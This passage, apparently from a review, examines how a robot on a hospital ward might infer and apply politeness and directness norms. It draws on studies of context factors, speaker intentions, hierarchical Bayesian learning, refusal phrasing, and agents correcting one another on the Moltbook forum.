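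In one example, a restaurant customer tells a waiter, "I could use some water." The rule that this is a request to fetch water has an interval of [0.9, 1.0]. If two people are working out together at a gym, the interval for the same rule is [0.35, 0.65].

To collect real data, Wen and colleagues first asked 163 people online what speakers might mean by sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?" Then 37 people on a college campus each imagined themselves in two of four situations, which varied by whether they were working as a waiter and whether they were in a restaurant or at a friend's house. For each of five sentences, they looked at a list of six interpretations and ticked all that seemed right.

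This produced 74 sets of answers per sentence. A rule that ignored the context could use all 74, a rule for one place or one role could use about 37, and a rule for one combination of the two could use between 17 and 20. The learned intervals for "Will you get me some noodles?", understood as a request to fetch noodles, show the effect:

| Where the rule applies | Sets of answers | Interval | Width |
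|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 74 | [0.88, 0.96] | 0.08 |
| The hearer is not a waiter | About 37 | [0.73, 0.97] | 0.24 |
| Not in a restaurant | 37 | [0.70, 0.97] | 0.27 |

Specifying the context roughly tripled the robot's ignorance but didn't change its conclusion. Wen and colleagues then kept only the rules whose intervals had a midpoint above a threshold. Of the 270 rules, 115 remained at a threshold of 0.5 and six at 0.81. None of those six specified both a place and a role.

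The midpoints are not fully reliable. When a speaker says "Can you get some noodles?" to a waiter, 27 per cent of participants thought the speaker might be asking permission to have noodles, and the same share thought the speaker might want the hearer to cook them. But the intervals for these two interpretations were [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291]. The algorithm processes the answers one at a time, so their order may have caused this difference.

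Wen and colleagues studied how to understand requests, not how to make them, but the robot on the ward could attach intervals to its weights in the same way. It would use the weights for a specific setting only once it had heard enough there to narrow their intervals. Until then, it would use its weights for hospitals in general.

### Shared context factors

Context factors are less wasteful of evidence. Three factors that are each either present or absent give only eight kinds of setting, however many names there are, and a robot may be able to recognise time pressure in a place it has never been. Lockshin and Williams proposed this model:

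P(N, I, F, C) = ∏ᵢ P(Nᵢ | I) P(I) ∏ⱼ P(Nᵢ | Fⱼ) P(Fⱼ | C) P(C)

Each Nᵢ stands for following one norm, such as being direct. I is the speaker's intention, each Fⱼ is a context factor, and C is the named setting, which affects the wording only through the factors. In the pharmacy, the robot would have to learn P(Fⱼ | C), for example how likely time pressure is there. It could reuse P(Nᵢ | Fⱼ) from the ward, for example how time pressure affects directness.

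Lockshin and Williams estimated P(Nᵢ | Fⱼ) from recordings of a board game. Eighteen students, in six groups of three strangers, played *Pandemic*, in which players work together to cure four diseases before they spread too far. The researchers recorded 5,642 utterances and noted which of three context factors were present for each:

- **Potential for harm:** the players were close to losing, for instance because fewer than five cards were left in the deck.
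- **Time pressure:** a timer was running. Three of the six groups had 90 seconds to decide on and make their moves in each turn.
- **Authority:** it was the speaker's turn. Everyone could give advice, but the player whose turn it was made the final decision.

They also labelled each utterance for directness, brevity and politeness. An utterance was direct unless it had the form of a conventional indirect speech act, such as "Can you build one there?" It was brief if its word count was in the bottom third for that game. It was polite if it contained thanks, deference, an apology, a compliment or "please". Indirectness did not count as politeness, since they measured it separately.

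Potential for harm and time pressure made people more direct and less polite:

| | Factor absent | Factor present | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct utterances, by potential for harm | 37.0% | 43.6% | Multiplied by 1.378 |
| Direct utterances, by time pressure | 38.0% | 43.8% | Multiplied by 1.486 |
| Polite utterances, by potential for harm | 33.5% | 26.5% | Divided by 1.59 |
| Polite utterances, by time pressure | 32.2% | 27.2% | Divided by 1.348 |

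Lockshin and Williams describe the figures in the last column as how many times "more likely" an utterance was to be direct or polite. But the figures are odds ratios from a logistic regression, so they make the effects look larger than the percentages do. The percentages differed by 5 to 7 points.

The evidence is also weaker than 5,642 utterances would suggest. The analysis seems to have treated every utterance as independent, although they came from only 18 people, each with their own habits. All the utterances under time pressure came from just three groups. If one of those groups happened to be blunt, some of its bluntness would have looked like an effect of time pressure.

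They found no significant effect on brevity (p = 0.181). They suggest this is because some utterances, such as acknowledgements, are short in any context. Their measure may also have hidden an effect. Because it compared each utterance with others from the same game, about a third of utterances in every game counted as brief. If the timer had made a whole group speak in shorter sentences throughout, the threshold for brevity would have fallen too.

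The estimates did not help to choose an utterance either. In all eight combinations of factors, the estimated probabilities of being direct, brief and polite were each below one half, so a robot that always chose the more likely option would be indirect, not brief and not polite in every setting. The highest estimate was 0.49, for directness under harm and time pressure without authority. In each combination the three probabilities also add up to 1, apart from rounding, even though an utterance can be direct, brief and polite at once. They may therefore have been rescaled to add up to 1, in which case the true figure behind 0.49 could be slightly above one half.

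The results for authority are hard to interpret because Lockshin and Williams are inconsistent about who holds it. They define it as authority of the hearer over the speaker "or vice versa", and recorded it as present when it was the speaker's own turn. But they say their main result shows that people under harm and time pressure were more polite when "speaking to an authority".

In that situation, the estimated probability of politeness was 0.29 with authority and 0.12 without it. If authority means that the speaker is in charge, as the recording method implies, the least polite players were those advising the person in charge. A robot that learned to be especially polite to its superiors in an emergency would then have learned the opposite of what the players did. *Leveraging Intentional Factors and Task Context to Predict Linguistic Norm Adherence* (Smith, Gorgemans and colleagues, 2022),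 which reused the transcripts, defines authority as the speaker's authority over the hearer. In either case, authority that passes to the next player every turn is a poor model of a consultant's authority over a junior doctor.

### Adding the speaker's intention

Two utterances in the same setting can differ because the speakers are trying to do different things. "Okay" is direct whether or not anyone is in a hurry. Smith and colleagues expected such differences to matter more than the context, so they labelled the intention behind each utterance in three ways:

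- **Direction:** whether it gives or asks for information. "Can you pass the salt?" usually counts as giving information, because it tells the hearer what the speaker wants.
- **Target:** whether it concerns the speaker or someone else.
- **Force:** whether it is about an action, an explanation, a clarification or an acknowledgement.

Smith and colleagues also revised the original labels and split utterances into separate dialogue moves. Two of the four coders labelled each item, and they disagreed on about 5 per cent of the intention labels. The analysis used 2,208 utterances, about 81 per cent of them direct. Smith and colleagues report that the six transcripts had between 526 and 1,200 moves each, which implies at least 3,830 in total, but they do not explain why this is higher than the number of utterances analysed.

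They then trained a decision tree to predict whether an utterance would be direct. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, and the training algorithm picks the questions that best separate the two kinds of utterance. The best tree amounts to a simple rule. Speak directly if any of the following is true, and indirectly otherwise:

1. The utterance is an acknowledgement.
2. There is potential for harm.
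3. The utterance is about the speaker.
4. The utterance asks for information.

When the robot asks to be plugged in, it tells the nurse what it wants her to do. On a quiet day, none of the four conditions holds, so the robot should say "Could you plug me in?" In an emergency, it should say "Plug me in." The tree does not include time pressure or authority.

Smith and colleagues trained the tree on 80 per cent of the utterances and tested it on the rest. They compared it with trees that used only the context or only the intention. The last row of this table is a calculation for a robot that always predicts "direct":

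| Information used | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Share of "indirect" predictions that were right | Share of indirect utterances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and intention | 67% | 0.60 | 32% | 62% |
| Context only | 65% | 0.50 | 19% | 24% |
| Intention only | 63% | 0.57 | 30% | 67% |
| None: always "direct" | About 81% | About 0.45 | None made | 0% |

Always answering "direct" is more accurate than using any of the trees, because most utterances were direct, but it misses every indirect one. Macro F1 scores each kind of utterance by combining the share that was found with the share of predictions of that kind that were right, then averages the two scores. By that measure, all three trees do better than always answering "direct". Smith and colleagues chose their trees by macro F1 and made errors on indirect utterances count three or four times as much during training, which is why the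 trees are somewhat less accurate.

The tree that used only the context did no better than chance at finding indirect utterances. Its figures imply that it labelled about 24 per cent of all utterances "indirect". Picking 24 per cent at random would also have found 24 per cent of the indirect ones, and 19 per cent of the picks would have been indirect. So in this game, at least, knowing the three context factors would hardly have helped a listener predict who would speak indirectly.

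Adding intentions to the context-only tree raised the share of indirect utterances it identified from 24 to 62 per cent. But Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the predictions of the full tree and those of the context-only tree (p = 0.61), and warned against strong claims about intentions. They used McNemar's test, which normally compares how many errors two models make in total. The two trees made almost the same number of errors, so the test is not a good way to judge whether intentions help with indirect utterances, which are less common.

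### When the labels change the answer

In the 2020 analysis, about 60 per cent of utterances were labelled indirect. After Smith and colleagues revised the labels and split up the utterances, only 19 per cent were, although the players had said the same things. Some of the change may come from the splitting and from utterances they left out, but for a learner, most utterances changed category.

This change is much larger than the effects the two studies were designed to detect. An increase from about 40 to 81 per cent direct speech multiplies the odds of directness by about six, while potential for harm and time pressure each multiplied them by less than 1.5. The change also reverses the default. Smith and colleagues observe that the 2020 models recommended indirect speech in every context, whereas most paths through their own tree end in direct speech. At least part of that difference must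 come from the labels.

A robot that inferred weights from these transcripts would have the same problem. It would conclude from the 2020 labels that directness matters little among the players, and from the 2022 labels that it matters a lot. Two robots that had listened to the same ward could therefore disagree about its norms because their programmers had defined "indirect" differently. For example, Lockshin and Williams counted "I think you should move here" as indirect, but someone else might call it a plain statement of opinion.

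Comparing settings is difficult partly because many utterances offer no real choice between direct and indirect wording. There is no conventional indirect way to say "Okay", so counting it as direct raises the measured level of directness without providing evidence about the weights. The robot would do better to count only requests, and to compare settings only if it measured both with the same definitions.

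### The same group of people

Two settings can share every context factor and still have different norms. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews several examples. British speakers use "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. In emails to university staff, British students show deference, but Australian students treat their lecturers as social equals. A robot that learned its habits on a ward in Leeds would have the wrong ones for a ward in Chicago, even if both wards were equally busy and formal.

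The robot therefore also needs to learn whether a request reflects the patient's own taste, the habits of the ward, or those of the whole country. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) models a similar problem with word meanings. When a conversation partner uses a word in an unfamiliar way, the listener has to decide whether only the partner uses it that way or everybody there does.

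They compared three ways of learning from several partners:

- **Complete pooling:** the listener treats everything as if it came from one speaker. This ignores differences between people.
- **No pooling:** the listener learns about each partner separately. This means starting from nothing with every stranger.
- **Partial pooling:** the listener learns about each partner and about the community at the same time.

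Partial pooling uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, meaning one with beliefs at more than one level:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

Θ represents what is typical in the community, φₖ is how partner k uses words, and Dₖ is what the listener has observed of that partner. P(Θ) is the listener's starting belief about the community, and P(φₖ | Θ) describes how far individuals tend to differ from what is typical. P(Dₖ | φₖ) comes from a speaker model, here the Rational Speech Act speaker.

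### How far one person should change the robot's expectations

The same structure works with a criterion weight in place of a word meaning. In their 2020 simulations, Hawkins and colleagues set both the variance of the listener's belief about the community's value and the variance of individuals around that value to 1. With these variances, suppose the robot starts out expecting a politeness weight of 2, then learns that one patient's weight is exactly 4. Its expectation for the next patient should rise to 3. After three patients with a weight of 4, it should rise to 3.5.

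In general, after n people whose weights the robot knows exactly, its expectation moves this fraction of the way from the starting value to their average:

n / (n + v)

The number v is the variance between individuals divided by the variance of the robot's starting belief about the community. It makes a large difference:

| People heard | Individuals differ little (v = 0.25) | As in the simulations (v = 1) | Individuals differ a lot (v = 4) |
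|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 91% | 71% |

The table also shows that when v is 1, the robot should never move more than halfway, however many requests it hears from a single patient. A robot that used complete pooling would treat fifty requests from one patient as fifty independent pieces of evidence about the ward.

In practice the robot doesn't know anyone's weight exactly, so its expectations should change more slowly. In one simulation, the listener had to learn which of two objects a word referred to, and met a new partner every four rounds. Its accuracy began at 50 per cent and improved quickly with the first partner. With the second, it fell almost to 50 per cent again, because the first partner's usage might have been a personal quirk. By the fourth partner, it started at about 75 per cent.

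People seem to generalise in a similar way. Hawkins and colleagues put 92 participants into 23 groups of four and had them describe abstract shapes to one another in a chat window. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with one partner and longer when the partner changed, but they started out shorter with each new partner than with the one before. Listeners likewise became more accurate over the rounds with one partner and less accurate after a change, but they started out more accurate with each new partner.

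*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) develops the model further and considers another explanation of the same experiment, that players learn about each partner separately and simply get better at describing shapes with practice. Practice alone would not explain why members of a group came to use the same words for the shapes while different groups settled on different words. Hawkins and colleagues call this pattern their best current evidence against the practice explanation and suggest further experiments to test it.

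### Groups within a community

A hospital ward is one group, and the robot shouldn't assume that other wards work the same way. *Respect the code* (Hawkins, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a level for groups between the individual and the population. With a variance of 1 at each level, as in the paper's simulations, learning one patient's exact weight should move the robot's expectation two thirds of the way toward that weight for other patients on the same ward, and one third of the way for patients on other wards.

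An experiment tested the idea on 132 people in 33 groups of four, each randomly labelled red or blue. After describing shapes to everyone in their own group, participants wrote descriptions for an imagined new member of that group and for a member of the other colour. They used an average of 8.0 words for their own group and 8.9 for the other. The second figure is close to the 9.4 words they had used at the start with their first partner, so they treated the other group almost as strangers.

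The difference was smaller than Hawkins and colleagues had expected, possibly because a randomly assigned colour is a weak reason to feel part of a group. In a second experiment, people who had not played tried to identify the shapes from these descriptions. They did slightly better with descriptions meant for the other group, but only when the writer had written those first. The model also relied on the listener already knowing who belonged to which group. A robot may have to work this out, and real people belong to several groups at once. A nurse, for example, may also be a parent and a union representative.

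Recent work with language models offers some evidence that norms learned from a group carry over to new situations within it. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), models inferred a culture's norms from repeated interactions and then used them in scenarios they had not seen. Their social reputation scores rose by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B did not improve for Saudi Arabia, so the result depended on both the model and the culture.

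### From word meanings to weights

The experiments by Hawkins and colleagues were about what words refer to, which differs from politeness in important ways. Their players learned after every round which shape the speaker had meant, but nobody tells the robot a patient's politeness weight. The players also shared an interest in settling on the same words, whereas a gruff patient may not want to talk like the others. *Respect the code* leaves open whether the model applies to prescriptive norms, which concern how people ought to behave. Even young children may expect some of these norms to hold across groups.

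There is better evidence that people track something like a criterion weight for each speaker. In *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016) had participants follow instructions from two speakers. One used adjectives such as "big" when they were needed. The other said things like "Click on the cup" when there were two cups of different sizes. Participants then guessed which speaker had given new instructions. They expected the first speaker to use other adjectives too, so they had learned something about each speaker beyond the words they had heard.

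A speaker who says "Click on the cup" may tend to give too little information or may simply like short sentences. To separate these, Pogue and colleagues had a speaker say "Click on the green cup" when both cups were green, which is longer but no more helpful. Listeners generalised mostly about informativeness, though some went by length. They did not generalise about informativeness in the same way from speakers who gave too much information. Pogue and colleagues had predicted this, because people add unnecessary adjectives so often that one more reveals little about a particular speaker. These results support the model's account of individuals, but they do not test whether listeners extend a speaker's weights to the community.

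A robot could also combine context factors with knowledge of groups and individuals. Its estimate of one criterion weight for person k would then be:

weight = Θ + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + δₖ

Θ is the group's usual weight, each F is 1 if a context factor is present and 0 if not, each b is the effect of that factor, and δₖ (delta) is how far person k differs from the group. Suppose the usual politeness weight on the ward is 3, time pressure lowers it by 1, and one patient's weight is 0.5 above average. The robot would expect that patient's weight to be 2.5 under time pressure. To separate the effect of time pressure from the patient's own manners, it would need to hear the same patient with and without time pressure, or many patients in each situation.

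None of these studies fitted such a model to requests. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a related experiment in which people would keep the same partner while the context changed. The formula is probably still too simple, because it assumes that each factor has the same effect in every group. The use of "please" suggests otherwise, since Americans are especially likely to avoid the word when there is a difference in power, while British speakers still use it routinely.

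## Choosing one's own utterance from the inferred weights

The robot on the ward is low on charge and has to ask a nurse to plug it in. It has heard one patient make the same request by saying "Could you plug me in, please?" From this, it assigned a probability of 0.88 to the courteous weights (1 for directness, 1 for brevity and 5 for politeness) and 0.12 to the brisk weights (2, 1 and 1). Gervits and colleagues wanted such hypotheses to constrain the robot's own choice of words, but did not say what the robot should do when the hypotheses lead to different words.

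### Three rules for an uncertain speaker

Every candidate gets a score under each hypothesis, computed with the same formula and face threats as in the inference. The last column shows the average of the two scores, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses.

| Candidate | Courteous weights | Brisk weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plug me in" | −3.5 | 1.1 | −2.95 |
| "Plug me in, please" | −3.5 | 0.3 | −3.04 |
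| "Could you plug me in?" | −2.0 | −0.4 | −1.81 |
| "Could you plug me in, please?" | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.90 |

The simplest rule is to act on the most likely hypothesis and ignore the other. Here that leaves the two questions tied, because under the courteous weights "please" adds exactly enough politeness to offset its extra length. The rule also treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

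Averaging over the hypotheses breaks the tie and puts "Could you plug me in?" ahead by about 0.1. The whole margin comes from the unlikely brisk hypothesis, since leaving out "please" helps the robot if the ward is brisk and does no harm if it is courteous.

Averaging the scores only makes sense if they are on the same scale under both hypotheses, which is doubtful. The courteous weights add up to 7 and the brisk ones to 4, so the courteous hypothesis has more influence than its probability warrants. With these weights, "Could you plug me in?" scores higher than "Plug me in" when the courteous hypothesis has a probability above 0.50. If the robot first rescaled both sets to add up to 1, the threshold would be 0.64, but at 0.88 it would make the same choice either way.

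A third rule excludes any candidate that is unacceptable under a plausible hypothesis. The robot needs a definition of "unacceptable", such as scoring more than a set amount below the best candidate under that hypothesis. If the amount is 1, the brisk weights exclude both questions and the courteous weights exclude both commands, so the robot can't say anything. If it is 2, the rule excludes only "Could you plug me in, please?", the one sentence the robot has heard on the ward. Exclusion therefore seems better suited to serious faults such as insults, and the robot can then choose among the remaining sentences by averaging.

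*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compares similar rules for a weightier decision, whether a simulated robot should obey a risky command. One robot could not obey when the risk was high. Another received a penalty for each harmful outcome, and training adjusted the penalty to keep harm within a limit. In conditions unlike those of their training, the first robot obeyed with harmful results for 8.3 per cent of risky commands, the second for 8.9 per cent, and a third, with a fixed penalty, for 9.9 per cent. These figures show only a small advantage for the ban, although according to the abstract it eliminated unsafe compliance. The advantage was probably small because the robots saw a noisy estimate of the risk, and a ban does not help when that estimate is wrong.

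### Applying the weights without repeating the phrase

With averaging, the robot says something slightly different from what it heard. The difference is easier to see with a larger favour, such as asking a nurse to fetch a charger from another floor, which doubles every face threat. The version with "please" now scores higher than the plain question, at −2.81 against −3.62. A robot that only repeated the patient's phrasing would say "please" for both favours. That risks over-imitation, or copying habits that are not norms, since the first patient may just have liked the word.

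Choosing what to say also differs from predicting what the next patient will say. The two hypotheses together predict that a patient will use one of the two commands about 26 per cent of the time. If the ward is courteous, most of these uses would be lapses, and the robot has no reason to reproduce them.

However, the robot should choose its utterance with the same speaker model it used for the inference. The averaged weights are 1.12 for directness, 1 for brevity and 4.52 for politeness. In the Pragmatic Parliament's voting system, politeness would have more votes than directness and brevity combined, and the robot would say "please" after all.

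### When rudeness costs more than wordiness

So far the robot has weighed politeness against brevity as it thinks the patients do. But its own mistakes may have different consequences. If it leaves out a "please", a nurse who feels slighted might not charge it, while an unnecessary "please" takes up half a second of the nurse's time.

"Please" costs 1 point for length and lowers the face threat by 0.2. With an average politeness weight of 4.52, it gains 0.2 × 4.52 = 0.904 points, slightly less than it costs. If rudeness counts k times as much, "please" wins once 0.904 × k is greater than 1, which happens when k is about 1.11. The less sure the robot is that the ward is courteous, the larger k has to be:

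| Probability of the courteous weights | Average politeness weight | Extra cost of rudeness needed for "please" to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4.20 | 19% |
| 0.88 | 4.52 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 4.92 | 2% |

The robot shouldn't add this extra penalty automatically. The patients presumably considered the nurses' feelings when they chose their words, so the inferred weights already include the usual consequences of being rude. Adding a penalty makes sense only if rudeness has worse consequences for a robot than for a patient, or if the designer wants a margin of safety.

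Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, found some evidence that it is worse for a robot to be too harsh than too polite. They showed 58 people in the United States videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either asked whether the student was sure about making such a request or rebuked the student, calling the request wrong.

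Participants clearly thought the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, and they liked Pepper less after it. There was weak evidence that they thought the question was too mild for the wallet, but the question did not noticeably affect how much they liked Pepper. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should err on the side of less face threat. The study used videos and tested only two requests and two responses, both refusals. It therefore gives some support for k above 1, but not for any particular value.

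### When the inferred norm does not fit

A robot that has correctly inferred the ward's norm may still have good reason to depart from it, because it learned the norm from patients and isn't a patient itself. Nurses have a duty of care to patients and may put up with bluntness from someone in pain that they wouldn't accept from a machine. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that a robot also has to consider its social standing. A strongly worded objection from a robot with low standing may have no effect on the group and may lower that standing further. The robot may therefore need to be more polite than the people it learned from.

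In an emergency, a robot may need to be less polite. With the averaged weights, "Plug me in" scores higher than "Could you plug me in?" only if the weight on directness rises from 1.12 to above 2.26, or if the weight on politeness falls by about half. Under the exponential rule, reaching that point means multiplying the odds of choosing the command over the question by about 3.1. In Lockshin and Williams's board game, potential for harm and time pressure together multiplied the odds of direct speech by only about 2. A robot that relied on those figures would still ask a nurse "Could you move, please?" when a crash team needed to get past. The game was a mild emergency, and a robot seldom hears how people speak in real ones, so it seems better for a designer to set the weights by hand.

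### Refusing and objecting

Inferred weights can help a robot phrase a refusal, but they don't tell it when to refuse. A robot that hears nurses agree to every request might even conclude that agreeing is the norm. Briggs and colleagues list five questions that it should ask first:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. Does its role oblige it to?
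5. Would the task violate a norm?

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a patient asking a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot should refuse and help the second patient. They argue that a machine must give reasons for any refusal, and that users should be able to override some refusals but not others. For example, a surgeon could override a refusal that protects only the surgeon, but not one that protects bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk.

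Their scheme is not entirely consistent. They say nobody should be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but their summary lets users override refusals made for the user's own safety. It also lets users override ethical refusals if they accept liability. One of their examples is an assistant that won't send phishing emails, and the recipients of those emails haven't agreed to the risk either.

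A robot that has decided to refuse can also be too polite. Briggs and colleagues warn that if a robot asks for clarification of an improper request instead of refusing it, people may see the request as more acceptable. A robot that asks "Which wallet?" implies that it would look if it knew which one. Pepper's question did not change how permissible participants thought the request was, probably because it showed no willingness to comply. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot that avoids this problem by stating which of the possible actions are forbidden, so its request for clarification is also a refusal.

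A refusal can also offer an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 people, mostly young and in Ukraine, rate written scenes in which someone gave a robot a risky order. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed something safer, such as fetching a dolly for a crate that was too heavy. Participants had not given the orders themselves, and someone who had, especially in a hurry, might appreciate a refusal less.

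People sometimes give way to a robot's objections. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants told a small robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built, and the robot protested. Between a third and a half of them gave up before the robot used up its limited number of protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so these studies don't show whether a robot can tell when to object.

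### Whether machines should be polite in the way people are

In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz argue for human-like manners. People tend to treat machines with the same social habits they use with one another, whatever they believe about them, and they often give robots indirect requests. Earlier studies of conversation also found that people prefer a response that addresses both the literal question and the request. When someone asks "Could you give me that?", "Yes. Here you go" seems more polite than "Here you go".

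Copying this habit mechanically can go wrong. If a busy robot answered both the literal question and the request when asked for water, it would say "Yes. Sorry, I am busy with a higher priority task." Someone who asks "Would you mind getting off my foot?" wants the other person to move and has little use for an answer to the question. Briggs and Scheutz proposed that the robot should choose its reply based on the criteria that matter most at the time, but they had not yet built this.

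One argument against human-like politeness in robots is that people are polite partly for their own sake. Yoon and colleagues model speakers as wanting to look good, and Jackson and colleagues assume that a robot has no face to protect. If so, weights inferred from people would make a robot more polite than it needs to be. Participants in the Battleship study rated Pepper as too polite before it had refused anything, at 59.8 where 50 was ideal. But they also rated it as too direct, so it isn't clear what they wanted changed.

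Although this argument shows that a robot doesn't need politeness to protect its pride, the robot may still need it to get help. The low-battery robot depends on a nurse's goodwill, so it has a reason to keep the manners that make people willing to help and drop those that only make the speaker look good.

### The robot's words as evidence for others

Suppose the ward is actually brisk, but the robot happened to hear an unusually polite patient and now says "Could you plug me in?" A second robot hears both the patient and the first robot, and treats them as two independent speakers. Its probability for the courteous weights rises to 0.96. If two more robots learn in the same way and make the same request, a newcomer that has heard all four speakers will reach 0.996, although the only independent evidence is one patient's request. Even if the newcomer then heard three patients in a row say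 "Plug me in", it would still lean very slightly towards the courteous weights.

The robots can thus reinforce an early error, much as Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents came to agree on pointless norms. They can limit this by giving less weight to speakers that learned from the same source, and by not counting their own or one another's utterances as evidence of what people want. To do this, they must know who learned from whom, which is difficult when people also pick up phrases from robots.

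If people do pick up the robots' phrases, the norm may change, and the mistaken belief may become true. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt (2024), in *Games, Norms, and Utterances*, combine several theories to explain how speech can change norms. One is the philosopher David Lewis's comparison of a conversation to a game with a scoreboard. Unlike in baseball, the score in a conversation tends to adjust so that whatever someone has said counts as correct play. Listeners who make the appropriateness assumption do something similar.

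Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt illustrate this with a scene from the film *In the Heat of the Night*. A police chief questioning Tibbs, a Black man he has arrested, addresses him with a racist insult. Tibbs replies that he is a police officer, which brings in the norms for how officers address one another, and the chief eventually calls him "officer". Such a change strictly lasts only as long as the conversation, and it can have a lasting effect only by altering beliefs that the participants take away with them. The authors suggest that listeners update these beliefs by Bayesian inference, but they set out what a full theory would need and do not provide a working model.

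They also cite experiments in which people became much less likely to follow a norm after seeing others break it, but not much more likely after seeing others follow it. If the same is true of speech, a robot that is too blunt could weaken a ward's courtesy more than a polite one could strengthen it. This is another reason to treat rudeness as the more harmful error.

### Whether agents correct one another

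Errors would matter less if someone objected and the speaker then changed course. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, looked for this on Moltbook, a public forum whose members are AI agents. They collected about 10.7 million comments from three weeks in early 2026 and compared five of its communities with five similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021. They found challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", then checked what happened next. They defined a repair as an attempt to resolve the issue, for example by clarifying, conceding or giving evidence.

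| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that got any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges followed by real repair, according to GPT-5.4 | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Challenges followed by real repair, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 22.2% |

The search phrases worked less well on Moltbook, where GPT-5.4 judged only 22 per cent of a sample of apparent challenges to be genuine, compared with 66 per cent on Reddit. Correcting for this as generously as possible raises the share of challenges with a reply to 8.4 per cent on Moltbook and 89.2 per cent on Reddit, which still leaves a large gap. Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap when they used only data from each Reddit community's first six months, so Moltbook's newness is unlikely to explain it.

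Moltbook agents seldom return to a discussion for any reason, so most of the gap isn't specific to correction. Even on Reddit, authors returned only 6.1 percentage points more often after a challenge than after other replies at a similar depth in the same thread. When Moltbook agents did return, they often addressed the criticism properly.

To find out why the forum's agents return so rarely, Zhang and colleagues gave challenges to four language models under different conditions, producing 48,000 responses. Seeing the text of the challenge had a large effect on all four. GPT-5.4 used the language of repair in 40.9 per cent of cases when it could see the challenge and 7.8 per cent when it couldn't. The rate was 7.3 per cent when it saw a comment of the same length on a related topic that challenged nothing, so the criticism itself made the difference. Notifying the models mattered less, and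 slightly reduced repair in one. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in how the forum presents replies to its agents, though the experiment did not reproduce the whole gap.

Agents on Moltbook object to one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) found complaints in 30 of 60 communities that were discussing a flood of automated posts elsewhere on the site. An agent that reads without posting could learn from such objections even if their targets never read them. But without a reply from the target conceding or defending the point, it would have to decide for itself who was right.

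## Inferring norms with language models

If the robot on the ward runs on a language model, it doesn't need formulas for the criteria, a list of candidate utterances or a speaker model. It can read a transcript of ward conversations, draft "Plug me in", and rewrite the draft until it sounds like the transcript. Or it can first state a rule, such as "patients phrase requests to nurses as questions", and then rewrite the draft to follow it.

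People may also produce behaviour by predictive pattern completion, much as a language model continues a text. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model them this way in *A theory of appropriateness that accounts for norms of rationality*. If they are right, criterion weights may describe people's choices well without producing them.

A language model can also pick up norms that the programmer never thought of. Suppose everyone on the ward says the nurse's name before asking for anything. The formulas for directness, brevity and politeness don't reward this, so no set of weights would lead the robot to do it, but a language model might notice the pattern. It can also adapt to a new ward as soon as it has a transcript, whereas the model that Gerard and Volkova trained on accepted replies would need retraining.

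When a language model copies a style, the designer has no explicit weights to check or change. Researchers can fit weights to the model's choices afterwards, as Murthy and colleagues did, but changing those weights wouldn't change the model. A stated rule is easier to check, though the model may not follow it reliably.

### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested how well language models learn norms about what to write. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, joined two agents running on GPT-5 Nano as a newcomer to their debate. The three debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Each agent answered with its reasons, then revised its answer over three rounds of discussion.

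The two established agents shared a rule that nobody told the newcomer, such as "include a tick in every message". The newcomer could read their answers if its latest message followed the rule. Otherwise, each of them replied "No response." The newcomer answered more questions correctly when it could read the others' reasoning, so it had a reason to learn the rule. It mostly watched on the early questions, but by the last one it always took part.

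There were 48 rules. Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of them from instructions that a computer can check, and built the other ten around invented words. They were arbitrary on purpose, so that a model could not already know them from its training. For example, a message had to:

- contain a particular symbol, emoji or word
- stay under 30 words
- begin with "Great question!"
- use "true" exactly twice
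- replace every "and" with the invented word "drendal"

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates stayed below 30 per cent accuracy, well below newcomers who could read the others' answers whatever they wrote. It seldom followed the rule, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model.

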